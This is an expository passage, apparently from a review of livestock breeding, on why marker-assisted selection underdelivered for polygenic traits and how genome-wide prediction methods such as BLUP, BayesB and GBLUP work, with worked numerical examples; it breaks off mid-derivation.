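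*Genomic selection in French dairy cattle*, a retrospective, reports that the programme had genotyped more than 70,000 animals after seven years. It describes the programme's efficiency as close to expectation and "rather limited", but not low enough to make the effort a failure. Fritz, Guillaume and colleagues report in *Use of QTL fine mapping results for marker-assisted selection in dairy cattle* that the French breeders updated the programme in October 2008 with results from a much denser set of markers.

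### The German programme

German Holstein breeders ran a smaller scheme with markers on three chromosomes. They had mapped the QTL in families of older bulls, so in 2002 they genotyped 3,600 more bulls to connect those families with the current generation. They then evaluated about 800 bulls a year. A computing centre in Verden calculated breeding values that included the QTL effects, and breeders used these values to choose the dams of future bulls and to decide which young bulls to progeny-test.

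The German model covered only bulls and bull dams. Breeders already collected tissue samples from these animals to confirm paternity, so the markers cost little extra. Weller thought that even a very modest genetic gain would justify them, but he reported no measured gain.

### Tests for tender and marbled beef

Beef breeders had a stronger reason to want DNA tests, since they cannot measure how tender a live animal's meat will be. By 2003 several companies were selling or developing tests. At a Beef Improvement Federation workshop that December, Mark Thallman of the US Meat Animal Research Center explained how researchers had developed one of these tests, using the gene for µ-calpain, an enzyme that breaks down muscle protein after slaughter.

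Researchers had found a QTL on chromosome 29 in the offspring of two crossbred bulls, one in the United States and the other in New Zealand. It affected shear force, the force needed to cut through a sample of meat, and the µ-calpain gene lay where the signal was strongest. Both bulls carried the same two forms of the gene, which differed at two SNPs that change the protein. One combination of SNP variants was associated with tender meat, another with tough meat and a third with meat in between.

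A third bull had two copies of the in-between combination, so the test would have predicted no difference among his calves. But he passed a tender variant of the QTL to some and a tough variant to others. Thallman took this as strong evidence that the in-between combination covered both good and poor variants, which the two SNPs could not separate. He still thought the test worked very well, and expected further SNPs to improve it.

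He was more critical of how some researchers evaluated such tests. If two breeds differ in size and researchers pool their animals, any marker more common in the larger breed will appear to affect size. Some studies used feedlot cattle of unknown breed and parentage, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether a marker was useful or only reflected a difference between breeds. Buyers therefore had good reason to want tests that someone besides the seller had validated.

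In 2007 a team led by Alison Van Eenennaam published such a validation for the US National Beef Cattle Evaluation Consortium, covering one commercial test for marbling, the fat within the muscle, and two for tenderness. The marbling test, which used two markers, showed no association with marbling score in about 400 Charolais-Angus crosses, and its association with the official quality grade fell just short of statistical significance.

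Both tenderness tests held up in more than 1,000 cattle, and the most and least tender genotypes differed by about 1 kg of shear force. Both tests used the two SNPs in the gene for µ-calpain, an enzyme known to tenderize meat, and each added a SNP in the gene for calpastatin, a protein that inhibits the enzyme. By contrast, one of the two markers in the marbling test was a SNP of no known function.

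A tenderness test gave breeders real information about a trait that is otherwise hard to select for. But the result was usually separate from the breeding values that the industry already calculated, so breeders had to decide how much weight to give it. Dekkers and van der Werf observed that most gene tests on the market were for single-gene characteristics, or predicted traits that the national evaluations did not include.

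### Why poultry breeders held back

In *Marker-assisted selection in poultry*, de Koning and Hocking (2007) found very few commercial applications of markers, although poultry breeders seemed well placed to use them. Chickens were the first livestock with a sequenced genome, and a handful of companies controlled the breeding stock.

By then 27 papers had reported 114 chicken QTL that passed a genome-wide significance test. Almost all came from experimental crosses, often between egg-laying and meat chickens, rather than from commercial lines. But follow-up work found many of the growth and carcass QTL in one commercial meat line.

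The companies also had less to gain than dairy breeders. Chickens reproduce quickly, and ordinary selection already brought satisfactory progress in growth and egg number. Poultry breeders were more interested in markers for disease resistance, eggshell quality and feed efficiency, which are harder to measure. They feared that the association between a marker and a trait would break down within a few generations, so they preferred known mutations, but nobody had found the mutations behind most of the QTL.

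De Koning and Hocking also mention limited staff and capital, and the risk of losing progress in other traits in a competitive market. The companies' caution seems reasonable, because the French cooperatives tested tens of thousands of animals for a small improvement in predicting young bulls, and poultry breeders had no five-year progeny test to shorten.

### Where DNA tests clearly worked

Genetic markers were much more useful when a single gene had a large effect. In their review, *Applied Animal Genomics*, Van Eenennaam, Weigel and colleagues (2013) conclude that breeders used markers "to great effect" to identify carriers of recessive variants, but that marker-assisted selection had generally failed to make breeding values significantly more accurate for traits shaped by many genes.

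The halothane gene in pigs is the classic example. Pigs with two copies of a faulty variant can die from the stress of transport, and their meat is often pale and watery. Their muscles go rigid when they breathe the anaesthetic halothane, so breeders could identify them by exposing young pigs to the gas. Most pigs with one copy did not react to the test and passed the variant on.

Suppose the variant makes up 20 percent of the copies of the gene. Then 4 percent of pigs have two copies and react to the gas, but 32 percent carry one copy. If breeders remove every reactor and mate the rest at random, the variant's frequency after n generations is 0.2/(1 + 0.2n). After ten generations it is still almost 7 percent. In 1991 Fujii and colleagues identified the mutation, in a gene that controls the release of calcium in muscle. A DNA test could then detect the carriers, and breeders who removed carriers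 as well as reactors could eliminate the variant from a herd in one generation. Some breeders kept the variant in selected lines because it also makes pigs leaner, and used the test to control which pigs inherited it.

Dairy breeders used the same kind of test against inherited defects. Calves with two faulty copies of the gene behind bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency cannot fight infections properly and usually die young. When Shuster and colleagues found the mutation in 1992, about 15 percent of American Holstein bulls and 6 percent of cows were carriers. A mating between two carriers produces an affected calf one time in four, so about 0.2 percent of calves would have had the disease. Artificial insemination had spread the defect through a few popular bulls, but it also made the disease easy to prevent. If an insemination company used only bulls free of the mutation, none of their calves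 would have the disease, even if nobody tested the cows.

In sheep, variants of the prion protein gene strongly affect susceptibility to classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Farmers cannot tell resistant sheep from susceptible ones by sight, and infected animals seem healthy for years. Geneticists classify the variants by the amino acids at three positions in the protein. The ARR variant gives strong resistance, and VRQ carries the greatest risk. From 2001, the British government's National Scrapie Plan offered tests to sheep breeders, who could then choose rams with two ARR copies, which pass one copy to every lamb.

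*FecB*, the Booroola fertility gene, was useful for a different reason, which is that some breeds had a valuable variant that others lacked. One copy of the variant raises a ewe's litter by about one lamb. Indian researchers introduced it into Deccani sheep in Maharashtra, and Dekkers and van der Werf cite this as a practical case where marker information was clearly valuable. The review *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* puts the impact of marker-assisted selection on livestock breeding at a minimal 10 percent, but names the halothane and Booroola genes as exceptions.

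To move such a gene, breeders cross the two breeds and then mate the carriers back to the breed they want to improve. Each backcross halves the share of the donor breed's genes, from 50 percent in the first cross to about 6 percent after three backcrosses. Half the offspring carry the wanted variant each time, and a DNA test identifies them at birth. The test is especially helpful for *FecB* in males, which can carry the gene but never have a litter. If breeders moved five genes at once, only one offspring in 32 would inherit all five. Dekkers and van der Werf considered moving several genes together impractical in livestock if every animal chosen for backcrossing had to carry them all.

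Chicken breeders also had success with Marek's disease, a viral infection that cost the poultry industry about US$1 billion a year. They selected birds using two versions of the B blood group, B21 and B12. This blood group reflects a cluster of immune genes that chickens usually inherit together. De Koning and Hocking report that breeders widely selected this way, using ordinary blood tests. More than one gene affects resistance to Marek's disease, since researchers found seven QTL for it in one experimental cross, but the B blood group alone had a large enough effect to be worth selecting on.

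These tests had several advantages that the dairy QTL lacked. Each test targeted one gene or one tight cluster of genes that made a large difference to the outcome breeders cared about. It detected the mutation itself or variants very close to it, so a result meant much the same in every family. Breeders usually knew which variant they wanted, and the alternatives to testing were poor, because carriers of a recessive defect look healthy and disease-resistant animals look like any others until infection arrives.

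The last condition was hard to meet in dairy cattle even when geneticists had found the gene. Weller regarded only two milk genes as proven, *DGAT1* and *ABCG2*. The *DGAT1* variant that raises fat yield also lowers protein yield, which breeders do not want. The better variant of *ABCG2* was already very common in all the major dairy populations, so selecting for it could add little.

### Dekkers's verdict

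In *Commercial application of marker- and gene-assisted selection in livestock* (2004), Dekkers reviewed how markers were used commercially across livestock species. Breeding companies had used molecular information for several decades, and its use was growing, but he concluded that it "has not lived up to initial expectations". Companies had mostly added tests to their existing programmes case by case, and he found it difficult to judge how successful these applications had been.

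Dekkers also wrote that the markers that are easiest to find are the hardest to use and offer the least extra gain, a trade-off the French programme illustrates. The practical demands of using markers had held back several programmes, and these demands are heaviest for markers that are informative only within families. He still saw opportunities for companies that planned their whole breeding strategy around molecular information and their business goals, and he summed up the prevailing attitude as "cautious optimism".

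## Why did a few loci fall short for polygenic traits?

A DNA test at a few loci improves a breeding value estimate only for the part that those loci contribute. For all the other genes, a breeder judging a newborn calf still has only the pedigree. The reliability of the combined estimate is

reliability = (1 − q) × R + q × K

where q is the share of the additive genetic variance due to the tested QTL, R is the reliability of the pedigree estimate, and K is the reliability with which the test predicts the QTL's contribution. The formula assumes that the QTL and the remaining genes vary independently, and that the pedigree predicts the remaining genes with reliability R.

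If the pedigree reliability is 0.30, the results are:

| QTL share of variance (q) | Reliability of the QTL part (K) | Overall reliability | Accuracy | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test | – | 0.30 | 0.55 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 39% |

The test adds q × (K − R) to the reliability. If the loci explain a tenth of the variance, even perfect knowledge of them raises accuracy by only 11 percent.

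### The conditions behind the 64 percent forecast

The most optimistic forecasts assumed a large q. In *The use of marker haplotypes in animal breeding schemes* (1996), Meuwissen and Goddard simulated a closed breeding nucleus through five generations of ordinary selection, then five that also used markers. In their main case, the marked QTL accounted for a third of the genetic variance. In the first generation with markers, genetic gain rose by 8.8 percent if the animals had their own records before selection, and by 38 percent if they were recorded only afterwards.

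The 64 percent figure was for a carcass trait. In the ordinary scheme, breeders slaughtered half of each family to measure the meat and chose parents from the other half. Markers raised the gain by 24 percent if breeders kept this scheme, and by 64 percent if they first used the markers to choose parents from all the animals and then slaughtered only the rejected ones. Much of the advantage therefore came from not having to slaughter half the candidates before choosing parents.

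Meuwissen and Goddard also varied the size of the QTL. When they halved its variance, the 38 percent gain fell to 16 percent, and when they halved it again, to 6 percent. The gain shrank faster than the variance because small effects are also harder to estimate. In their derivation, the reliability of the QTL part is

K = V / (V + σ²/n)

where V is the variance due to the QTL, σ² is the error variance of a record, and n is the number of copies of a QTL variant that the markers trace to animals with records. If V is 2 percent of σ² and n is 50, K is 0.5. If V is 1 percent, K is 0.33, so halving the variance cuts the part that breeders can predict, V × K, to a third.

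A later review, *Genomic selection in livestock populations* (Goddard, Hayes and Meuwissen, 2010), describes the gain as nearly proportional to the share of genetic variance that the markers explain. The simulated gains rose somewhat more steeply than that, but the gain is still small when the markers explain little of the variance.

More loci would have helped. When the simulated trait had three QTL of different sizes, tracing them one at a time raised the gain by 28.3, 13.4 and 4.6 percent, a total of 46.3 percent. Tracing all three together raised it by 46.8 percent. Breeders could therefore expect the benefits of separate loci to add up, if they could find enough of them.

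### How many genes, and how large

Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *The distribution of the effects of genes affecting quantitative traits in livestock*, estimated how much variance the undetected genes held. They collected 50 significant QTL effects from three dairy experiments and 32 from pig crosses, and expressed each in standard deviations of its trait. They then fitted a distribution of true effects to these reports, allowing for measurement error and for unreported small effects. The reported dairy effects averaged 0.32 standard deviations, but the fitted distribution averaged only 0.08.

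They predicted that 50 to 100 of the genes affecting a typical trait varied among dairy cattle, and that the 17 percent with the largest effects accounted for 90 percent of the genetic variance. That would be only about 9 to 17 genes, but they were hard to find because most experiments could detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more. If geneticists had found every QTL above that size and measured it without error, they would have explained 58 percent of the variance in dairy cattle and 20 percent in pigs. To explain 90 percent, they needed to detect effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the 100 kg milk QTL in the earlier example. For a 73 percent chance of detecting a QTL that small, an experiment would need 4,000 progeny-tested sons from 20 grandsires, and 400,000 granddaughters.

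Hayes and Goddard estimated that an average dairy sire carried two different variants at about ten QTL for each trait, but the two main scans in their data had detected only 0.14 and 0.36 QTL per sire per trait.

Even the 58 percent is probably too high for a trait such as milk yield. It describes an average trait, and the data included fat and protein percentage, which have some unusually large QTL. The fit also included no small effects from the experiments, so Hayes and Goddard warned there might be more small QTL than they predicted. Their distribution accounted for about 30 percent less variation among a sire's offspring than published heritabilities implied, which also suggests they predicted too few small QTL. *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, a 2010 study of German Holsteins, found more support for a few major genes and many small ones than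 for a trait dominated by a few large QTL.

In *Genetic Architecture of Complex Traits and Accuracy of Genomic Prediction*, Hayes, Pryce and colleagues (2010) later used genome-wide SNP data to compare three traits in Holstein bulls. For fat percentage, they cite an estimate that *DGAT1* alone accounts for 30 percent of the variation. For the proportion of black in the coat, three loci together explained 24 percent. For "overall type", a combined score of several aspects of a cow's build, they found only small effects. A few SNP associations with type seemed to replicate in a second group of bulls, but about as many would have done so by chance.

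Hayes and colleagues then divided the genome into segments of 50 SNPs and estimated how much variance each contributed. For both type and coat colour, segments that each explained less than 0.1 percent of the genetic variance together seemed to account for half of it. Coat colour therefore had a few large loci and many small ones.

The contrast also appeared when the researchers predicted bulls' genetic merit from the SNPs with the largest estimated effects. For coat colour, fewer than ten SNPs gave about 95 percent of the accuracy of using all the SNPs, whereas type needed 2,000 SNPs to exceed 90 percent. With only 327 bulls, the researchers could not estimate small effects well enough for them to improve the predictions, so the coat colour result does not mean that ten loci held nearly all the variance.

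Other species and traits show a similar range. Dekkers (2012), in *Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding*, divided the chicken genome into about 1,000 regions. Fewer than 50 regions accounted for over half of the variance that SNPs captured in egg weight, but more than 320 were needed to account for that much in shell strength. *Genetic architecture of quantitative traits in beef cattle* (2020) puts the largest contributions to some carcass traits at up to 4.79 percent of total variance. A mouse experiment described in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010) found 843 QTL for 97 traits. Only ten explained more than 10 percent of the variance in any trait, and none explained more than 3.5 percent of the variance in body weight or length.

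Notter, in *Multiple-Trait Selection in a Single-Gene World* (2004), made the same calculation for a DNA test sold to beef breeders. The test detected a marker in the thyroglobulin gene. Reported differences in marbling score between animals with two copies of one variant and animals with two copies of the other ranged from 3.5 to 11 percent. Notter assumed a difference of 8 percent and a marker frequency of one half. Under those assumptions, the marker accounted for about 11 percent of the additive variance in marbling, so it would take nine independent genes with effects of that size to explain all of it. If the reported effect was too large, the marker's true share was smaller.

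### Why reported effects were too large

A weak effect is more likely to pass a significance threshold when chance has inflated its estimate. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 standard deviations, the standard error is 0.08, and the threshold is three standard errors, or 0.24. Every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.4 times the true effect. Only 4 percent of experiments would detect the QTL, and their estimates would average 0.27.

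The exaggeration is worse for variance, which depends on the square of the effect. Suppose a trait's genetic variance comes entirely from 100 independent QTL of this size, each contributing equally. A scan would detect about four of them. Those four account for 4 percent of the genetic variance, but calculating their share from the estimated effects would give about 30 percent.

Estimates for large QTL are inflated much less. With a true effect of 0.30 and the same standard error, 77 percent of experiments would detect the QTL, and the significant estimates would average 0.33. The well-proven effect of *DGAT1* was therefore a poor guide to how reliable the weaker findings were.

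Geneticists call this bias the Beavis effect, or the winner's curse. William Beavis described it in the early 1990s, and *Theoretical basis of the Beavis effect* (Xu, 2003) summarizes his simulations of QTL experiments of different sizes. On average, estimates of the variance due to correctly identified QTL were far too high with 100 progeny, slightly too high with 500, and fairly close to the true value with 1,000. *Unveiling the Mysteries of Non-Mendelian Heredity in Plant Breeding* adds that an experiment with about 100 progeny may have only a 3 percent chance of detecting a small QTL, and when it does detect one, it usually exaggerates the effect tenfold.

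Xu explained the bias mathematically as the result of sampling from a distribution cut off at the significance threshold. King and Long (2017), in *The Beavis Effect in Next-Generation Mapping Panels in Drosophila melanogaster*, note that the bias grows as statistical power falls, so it is worst for small samples and QTL with small effects.

Estimates of the variance due to a locus are also biased upward even without a significance threshold. Wang, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Estimating genetic variance contributed by a quantitative trait locus*, point out that squaring an estimated effect also squares its error. In the example, the squared estimate would average 0.10² + 0.08² = 0.0164 over all experiments, significant or not. The true value is 0.0100, so the estimated variance would be 64 percent too high on average.

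Hayes and Goddard worked out how much breeders should discount the published livestock effects. A dairy QTL with an estimated effect of 0.4 standard deviations and a standard error of 0.1 was probably overestimated by 22 percent. Most of the reported effects above one standard deviation had a standard error of about 0.25, and dairy effects with that standard error were overestimated by 55 percent. Estimates between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations had a high probability of coming from stretches of chromosome with no QTL.

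Such errors lead breeders to give the test too much weight. If they believe a marker adds 270 kg of milk when it adds only 100 kg, they will prefer a calf that carries it to a brother that is 200 kg better on all other genes. Meuwissen and Goddard simulated the extreme case, in which breeders selected for a nonexistent QTL that they believed explained a third of the genetic variance. Gain in the first generation was 14 percent lower than under ordinary selection.

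The remedy is to shrink uncertain estimates towards zero, which genome-wide prediction does for every marker. The French evaluation also shrank its QTL effects, but the amount depended on how much variance the breeders attributed to each QTL. Overestimating that variance leads to too little shrinkage. This may be one reason why half-sisters differed less than predicted in the programme's early check, though that check was too imprecise to establish the cause.

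### Learning the effects family by family

Because linkage phase differed between families, dairy breeders often had to judge a marker from one family's records. In the earlier example, the M and m sons of a grandsire differed by 40 kg in their daughters' average milk yield, and these averages had a standard deviation of 240 kg. With 25 sons in each group, the estimated difference has a standard error of 68 kg, so the breeder would favour the wrong variant in about 28 percent of such families. If the linkage phase were the same in every family, the breeder could combine 700 sons from many families. The standard error would fall to about 18 kg, and the risk of choosing wrongly to about 1 percent.

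This uncertainty lowers K in the reliability formula. If the QTL in the simulation of the French programme accounted for half the genetic variance and the pedigree reliability was 0.30, the gains of 0.038 to 0.114 with the 2006 data imply a K of only about 0.38 to 0.53.

Meuwissen and Goddard's forecasts depended heavily on how much family data breeders had. The main forecasts assumed marker data on five earlier generations. With data on only the candidates and their parents and grandparents, the first-generation gain fell from 38 to 6 percent for traits recorded after selection, and from 8.8 to 2.8 percent for traits recorded before it. A breeder starting a new programme would have been closer to the lower figures, and would have had to pay for several generations of DNA tests to reach the higher ones.

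Family-specific effects also made it harder to raise a small q by following more loci. Fernando and Grossman's method gives each animal two effects per QTL, one for the variant from each parent. Dekkers and van der Werf point out that each additional QTL therefore adds two equations per animal, which limits how many regions an evaluation can include. With a million animals in the pedigree, ten QTL would add 20 million equations.

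### Gains that run out

Selection also uses up the variance at a QTL. Suppose half the copies in the population are Q at the QTL where each copy of Q adds 100 kg of milk. Making Q universal would raise the population average by 100 kg, after which this QTL could add nothing more. Ordinary selection achieved about that much in American dairy cattle every year, and in time it would also have made Q more common.

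In Meuwissen and Goddard's simulation, the advantage of markers fell from 38 percent in the first generation to 15 percent over five generations for traits recorded after selection, and from 8.8 to 2 percent for traits recorded before it. By the fifth generation of marker-assisted selection, more than 90 percent of the variance at the QTL was gone. Meuwissen and Goddard concluded that markers would give a lasting increase in the rate of gain only if geneticists kept finding new QTL. Notter similarly argued that a DNA test for beef stops being useful once every animal carries the good variant, whereas performance records automatically reflect the effects of other genes as they become important during selection.

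In 1994 Gibson described how marker-assisted selection can also reduce the long-term response to selection. Suppose one bull gets 100 kg from his QTL variants and 200 kg from his other genes, while another gets 0 kg from the QTL and 250 kg from his other genes. The first bull is better by 50 kg, so selecting on the total favours him. But the breeder gives up 50 kg in the other genes to get a QTL variant that ordinary selection would probably have spread anyway. If this happens repeatedly, a population under marker-assisted selection can fall behind one under ordinary selection once every animal in both has the good variant.

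Breeders could reduce this loss by giving the QTL less weight. Dekkers and van der Werf cite selection indexes that maximize long-term response, or balance it against short-term response. They also judge that simply adding the QTL and polygenic estimates is close to optimal when breeders select on several QTL and care mainly about early gains. Meuwissen and Goddard point out that early gains are also worth the most economically. The Gibson effect is a drawback of favouring one locus, but it develops over generations, so it cannot explain why markers added so little to the evaluation of the first young bulls in the French programme.

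### Several traits at once

A simple example shows why Dekkers and van der Werf warned against applying single-trait forecasts to a whole breeding programme. Suppose growth and meat quality have equal economic value and vary independently. A breeder can estimate growth with an accuracy of 0.6 and meat quality with an accuracy of only 0.3. For a given selection intensity, the total response is proportional to

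√(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67

If a DNA test raises the accuracy for meat quality to 0.45, the response in a programme selecting only for meat quality would rise by 50 percent. In the programme that selects for both traits, the total response rises by only 12 percent, to √(0.6² + 0.45²) = 0.75. The response in meat quality doubles, but the response in growth falls by 11 percent, because the breeder now chooses some animals for their meat that would not have qualified on growth.

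The breeder is still better off, and would benefit more if meat quality dominated profit.

Some QTL also affect more than one trait directly. Notter expected the markers with the largest effects on one trait to carry the greatest risk of unwanted effects on others. In dairy cattle, for example, the *DGAT1* variant that raises fat yield also lowers protein yield.

### Was cost the real obstacle?

A different explanation for the disappointing record is that the genetics was good enough, but the tests cost too much and did not fit breeders' existing evaluations. Dekkers lists the cost of genotyping even a handful of markers among the main reasons for limited use. His other reasons are that most studies used experimental crosses instead of breeding populations, most QTL explained little variance, and many findings failed to replicate.

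Adding marker data to national evaluations was particularly difficult in beef cattle. Breeders chose which animals to test and which results to report, so Notter expected many animals to have no marker data and many others to have data for only some markers. He thought breed associations would have to take control of the data and decide which animals to test. Dekkers and van der Werf doubted that it was worth rebuilding a whole evaluation system when only a small proportion of animals had DNA tests.

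These obstacles help explain why few breeders adopted marker-assisted selection, but not why those who did gained so little. The French programme had largely overcome both problems, yet its markers barely improved predictions of later progeny tests. For the same bulls, the markers clearly helped with fat percentage, which is affected by the large QTL at *DGAT1*, but hardly helped with protein yield, and cheaper tests of the same markers would not have changed that difference.

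A 2015 review, *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, also attributes the shortfall mainly to the difficulty of finding reliable markers for complex traits. The halothane test in pigs supports this view, since breeders were willing to pay for a DNA test when one gene made enough difference.

The price of DNA tests did limit the size of mapping experiments, and so the number of small QTL that geneticists could detect. It also kept breeders from testing markers densely across the whole genome. Haley and Visscher (1998) already expected that cheap, dense markers could make "total genomic selection" possible, with each region of the genome weighted appropriately. By 2012, according to Dekkers, breeders could test an animal for tens of thousands of SNPs for less than $150. At that price, they no longer had to decide in advance which few loci to test.

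## How does genome-wide prediction use every marker at once?

In *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) worked out how to predict breeding values from thousands of markers across the whole genome, years before breeders could afford to test animals for that many. They tried the method on simulated animals because no laboratory could yet produce the data cheaply. Hayes later told the genetics site Genes to Genomes that the paper was "a bit of a thought piece" and attracted little attention until SNP chips arrived.

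Breeders first estimate the effect of every part of the genome in a reference population of animals with both marker data and trait records. They then test a young animal's DNA and add up the estimated effects of all the parts it inherited. They don't pick out the significant markers at either step.

### A record as a sum of effects

The model for a record on animal j is

y_j = μ + Σ x_ij g_i + e_j

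Here y_j is the record of animal j, μ is the mean, g_i is the effect of one copy of DNA variant i, and x_ij is the number of copies the animal carries (0, 1 or 2). The error e_j covers feed, weather, chance and any genetic differences that the markers miss. For a calf with no record, the prediction is the sum of the estimated effects of all the variant copies it carries.

Meuwissen and colleagues divided the genome into 1 cM segments between neighbouring markers. They gave a separate effect to each haplotype in each segment, where a haplotype is a particular combination of marker variants on one chromosome. Breeders who have SNP data can use the same equation with one effect per SNP.

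The model relies on population-wide linkage disequilibrium, so the markers must be dense enough that every QTL has one nearby. Breeders can then estimate each marker's effect from all families together.

### More effects than records

Ordinary least squares finds the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose the only record is from a cow that gives 300 kg more milk than the mean and carries one copy of each of two variants. Effects of 300 and 0 kg fit her record perfectly, but so do 150 and 150, or 1,000 and −700. These solutions give very different predictions for a calf that inherits only the first variant.

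When there are more marker effects to estimate than records, least squares has no unique solution. It can usually fit every record exactly, but the estimated genetic effects then include all the variation caused by feed, weather and chance.

One solution is to estimate fewer effects. Meuwissen and colleagues tested a version in which they analysed each segment separately, then estimated the effects of the most significant segments together and set all others to zero. Hayes (2007), in *QTL Mapping, MAS, and Genomic Selection*, explains the two weaknesses of this approach. The significance threshold must be strict enough to leave fewer effects than records, and the estimates that pass it are too large on average because of the winner's curse.

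### Shrinkage

The alternative is to keep every effect and pull all the estimates towards zero. Ridge regression does this by minimizing

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared effects

A larger λ penalizes large effects more heavily. In the example with one cow, setting λ to 1 gives a unique solution of 100 kg for each variant. The two variants get equal estimates because nothing in the data separates them, and the remaining 100 kg is treated as error. With ten such cows averaging 300 kg above the mean, the estimate would be 143 kg per variant. Shrinkage decreases as records accumulate, as it does when BLUP evaluates a bull from more daughters.

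BLUP is ridge regression with λ set to the error variance divided by the variance of the effects. If effects are small compared with the noise in the records, λ is large and the estimates shrink a lot.

Hayes simulated a marker with a true effect of 1. Least squares estimated the effect at 1.28, and BLUP, with a λ of 2.08, estimated it at 0.81. In another example he fitted nine haplotype effects to five records, which are too few for least squares to have a unique solution. BLUP gave an estimate of 0.20 for a haplotype with a true effect of 1, and estimates of 0.19 and −0.19 for two haplotypes with no effect. The correlation between predicted and true breeding values in five new animals was still 0.58. Five animals are too few to measure the method's accuracy, but the example shows that BLUP can produce usable predictions even when there are more effects than records.

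### What BLUP, BayesA and BayesB assume

BLUP assumes that the effects in every segment come from the same normal distribution, so every segment has the same expected contribution to the genetic variance. This is clearly wrong for a trait such as fat percentage, where *DGAT1* has a very large effect. With equal amounts of data, BLUP shrinks an estimate near *DGAT1* by the same proportion as one in a stretch of DNA with no relevant genes.

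BayesA gives each segment's effect its own variance, drawn from a scaled inverse chi-square distribution with about four degrees of freedom. Most of these variances are small and a few are large. The resulting effects follow a t distribution, which makes very large effects more likely than a normal distribution does.

No simple formula gives the BayesA estimates, so Meuwissen and colleagues used Gibbs sampling. The computer starts with small effects for every segment and draws a variance for each segment that is consistent with its current effects. It then draws new effects that are consistent with those variances and the records, and repeats the cycle many times. A segment with strong support in the data tends to get a large variance, so its effects shrink less in the next cycle.

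BayesB also assumes that many segments contain no QTL, so it gives each segment a fixed prior probability of having no effect. It needs a more elaborate sampling procedure, because Gibbs sampling would never return a segment's variance to zero once its effects were nonzero. *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction of genome-wide estimates of genetic value* (Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues, 2009) later replaced the sampling with a much faster calculation that lowered accuracy by only 0.011.

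A simplified version of BayesB shows how the method differs from BLUP. Suppose the data alone estimate each marker's effect with a standard error of 30 kg. BLUP assumes that the true effects have a standard deviation of 30 kg, so it halves every estimate. The simplified BayesB assumes the same total variance but assigns all of it to 5 percent of the markers, whose effects therefore have a standard deviation of 134 kg.

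| Estimate from the data alone | After BLUP | After simplified BayesB |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | 15 kg | 0.5 kg |
| 90 kg | 45 kg | 39 kg |
| 150 kg | 75 kg | 143 kg |

BayesB treats the smallest estimate as noise and leaves the largest almost unchanged. This helps if a few markers account for most of the variance, but if thousands of markers each have a small effect, BayesB discards information that BLUP would keep.

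### The 2001 simulation

Meuwissen and colleagues simulated a genome 1,000 centimorgans long, a third as long as the cattle genome, with a marker every centimorgan. The effective population size was 100, meaning that variant frequencies drifted by chance as fast as in an ideal population of 100 animals mating at random. This drift created linkage disequilibrium between the haplotypes and the QTL.

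The simulation had about 50,000 haplotype effects to estimate, or roughly 50 per segment, and only 2,000 animals with records. The researchers then predicted the breeding values of these animals' offspring, which had marker data but no records. The results are averages over five simulation runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Reliability | True difference per unit of predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
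| Least squares, largest effects only | 0.318 | 0.10 | 0.285 |
| BLUP, all segments | 0.732 | 0.54 | 0.896 |
| BayesA | 0.798 | 0.64 | 0.827 |
| BayesB | 0.848 | 0.72 | 0.946 |

With least squares, an animal predicted to be 100 kg better than another was on average only about 28 kg better. BLUP more than doubled the accuracy, although it assumed equal variances across segments, which was far from true in the simulated genome. BayesB, which let the variance differ between segments, raised the accuracy by another 0.12. Most of the improvement over least squares therefore came from keeping all the effects and shrinking them, and a smaller part came from more realistic assumptions about the genes.

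BayesB's accuracy was clearly above 0.71, the highest possible from the parents' breeding values alone, so the markers must have captured some of the differences between full siblings.

The simulation could not show how well the methods would work on real traits. Meuwissen and colleagues matched their Bayesian priors to the distribution of gene effects that Hayes and Goddard had estimated from livestock experiments, and that distribution was uncertain. They found that the Bayesian methods kept their advantage even when the prior was incorrect, but they could not test every way a real trait might differ. The model also added up the effects of separate variants, and in 2007 Hayes still listed the influence of non-additive effects as an open question.

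The simulated markers were also far more informative than any that breeders had in 2001. Geneticists measure disequilibrium between two places by r², the share of the variation at one that the other predicts. Hayes reports that r² between neighbouring markers in the simulation was about 0.2. To reach that level in dairy cattle, breeders would need a marker every 100,000 DNA letters, or about 30,000 markers, whereas Georges and colleagues had used 159. In another simulation that Hayes cites, lowering r² between neighbours from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.68.

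BayesB's lead over BLUP also depends on the number of genes affecting the trait. In simulations with 60,000 SNPs, reported in *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation* (2011), BayesB had an accuracy of 0.82 with 100 QTL, compared with 0.56 for a version of BLUP. The accuracies were 0.65 and 0.59 with 1,000 QTL, and 0.57 and 0.58 with 10,000. According to Dekkers, the two approaches performed similarly in most studies of real livestock, except for traits with known genes of large effect.

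### The same predictions from relationships

GBLUP gives exactly the same predictions as BLUP on marker effects, without estimating those effects. It uses the markers to measure how similar animals are, then predicts each animal from the records of those it resembles. An example with two recorded cows, one calf and four markers shows why the two methods agree. At each marker, an animal is coded 1 if it has two copies of one variant, −1 if it has two copies of the other, and 0 if it has one of each.

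| Animal | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | Record, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +80 kg |
| Cow B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | +40 kg |
| Calf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

If λ is 4, the estimated marker effects are 15, 5, 15 and 5 kg. The calf's prediction is 15 + 5 + 15 + 0, or 35 kg.

For GBLUP, the similarity of two animals is the sum of the products of their marker codes. The calf's similarity is 3 with cow A and 1 with cow B. Each cow has a similarity of 4 with herself, and the two cows have a similarity of 0 with each other. The calf's prediction is

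3 × 80/(4 + 4) + 1 × 40/(4 + 4) = 35 kg

The second 4 in each bracket is λ. When the recorded animals resemble each other, breeders have to solve a set of simultaneous equations, but the two methods still agree. If Z is the table of marker codes for the recorded animals, y is the list of records, and z is the calf's list of codes, the two predictions are

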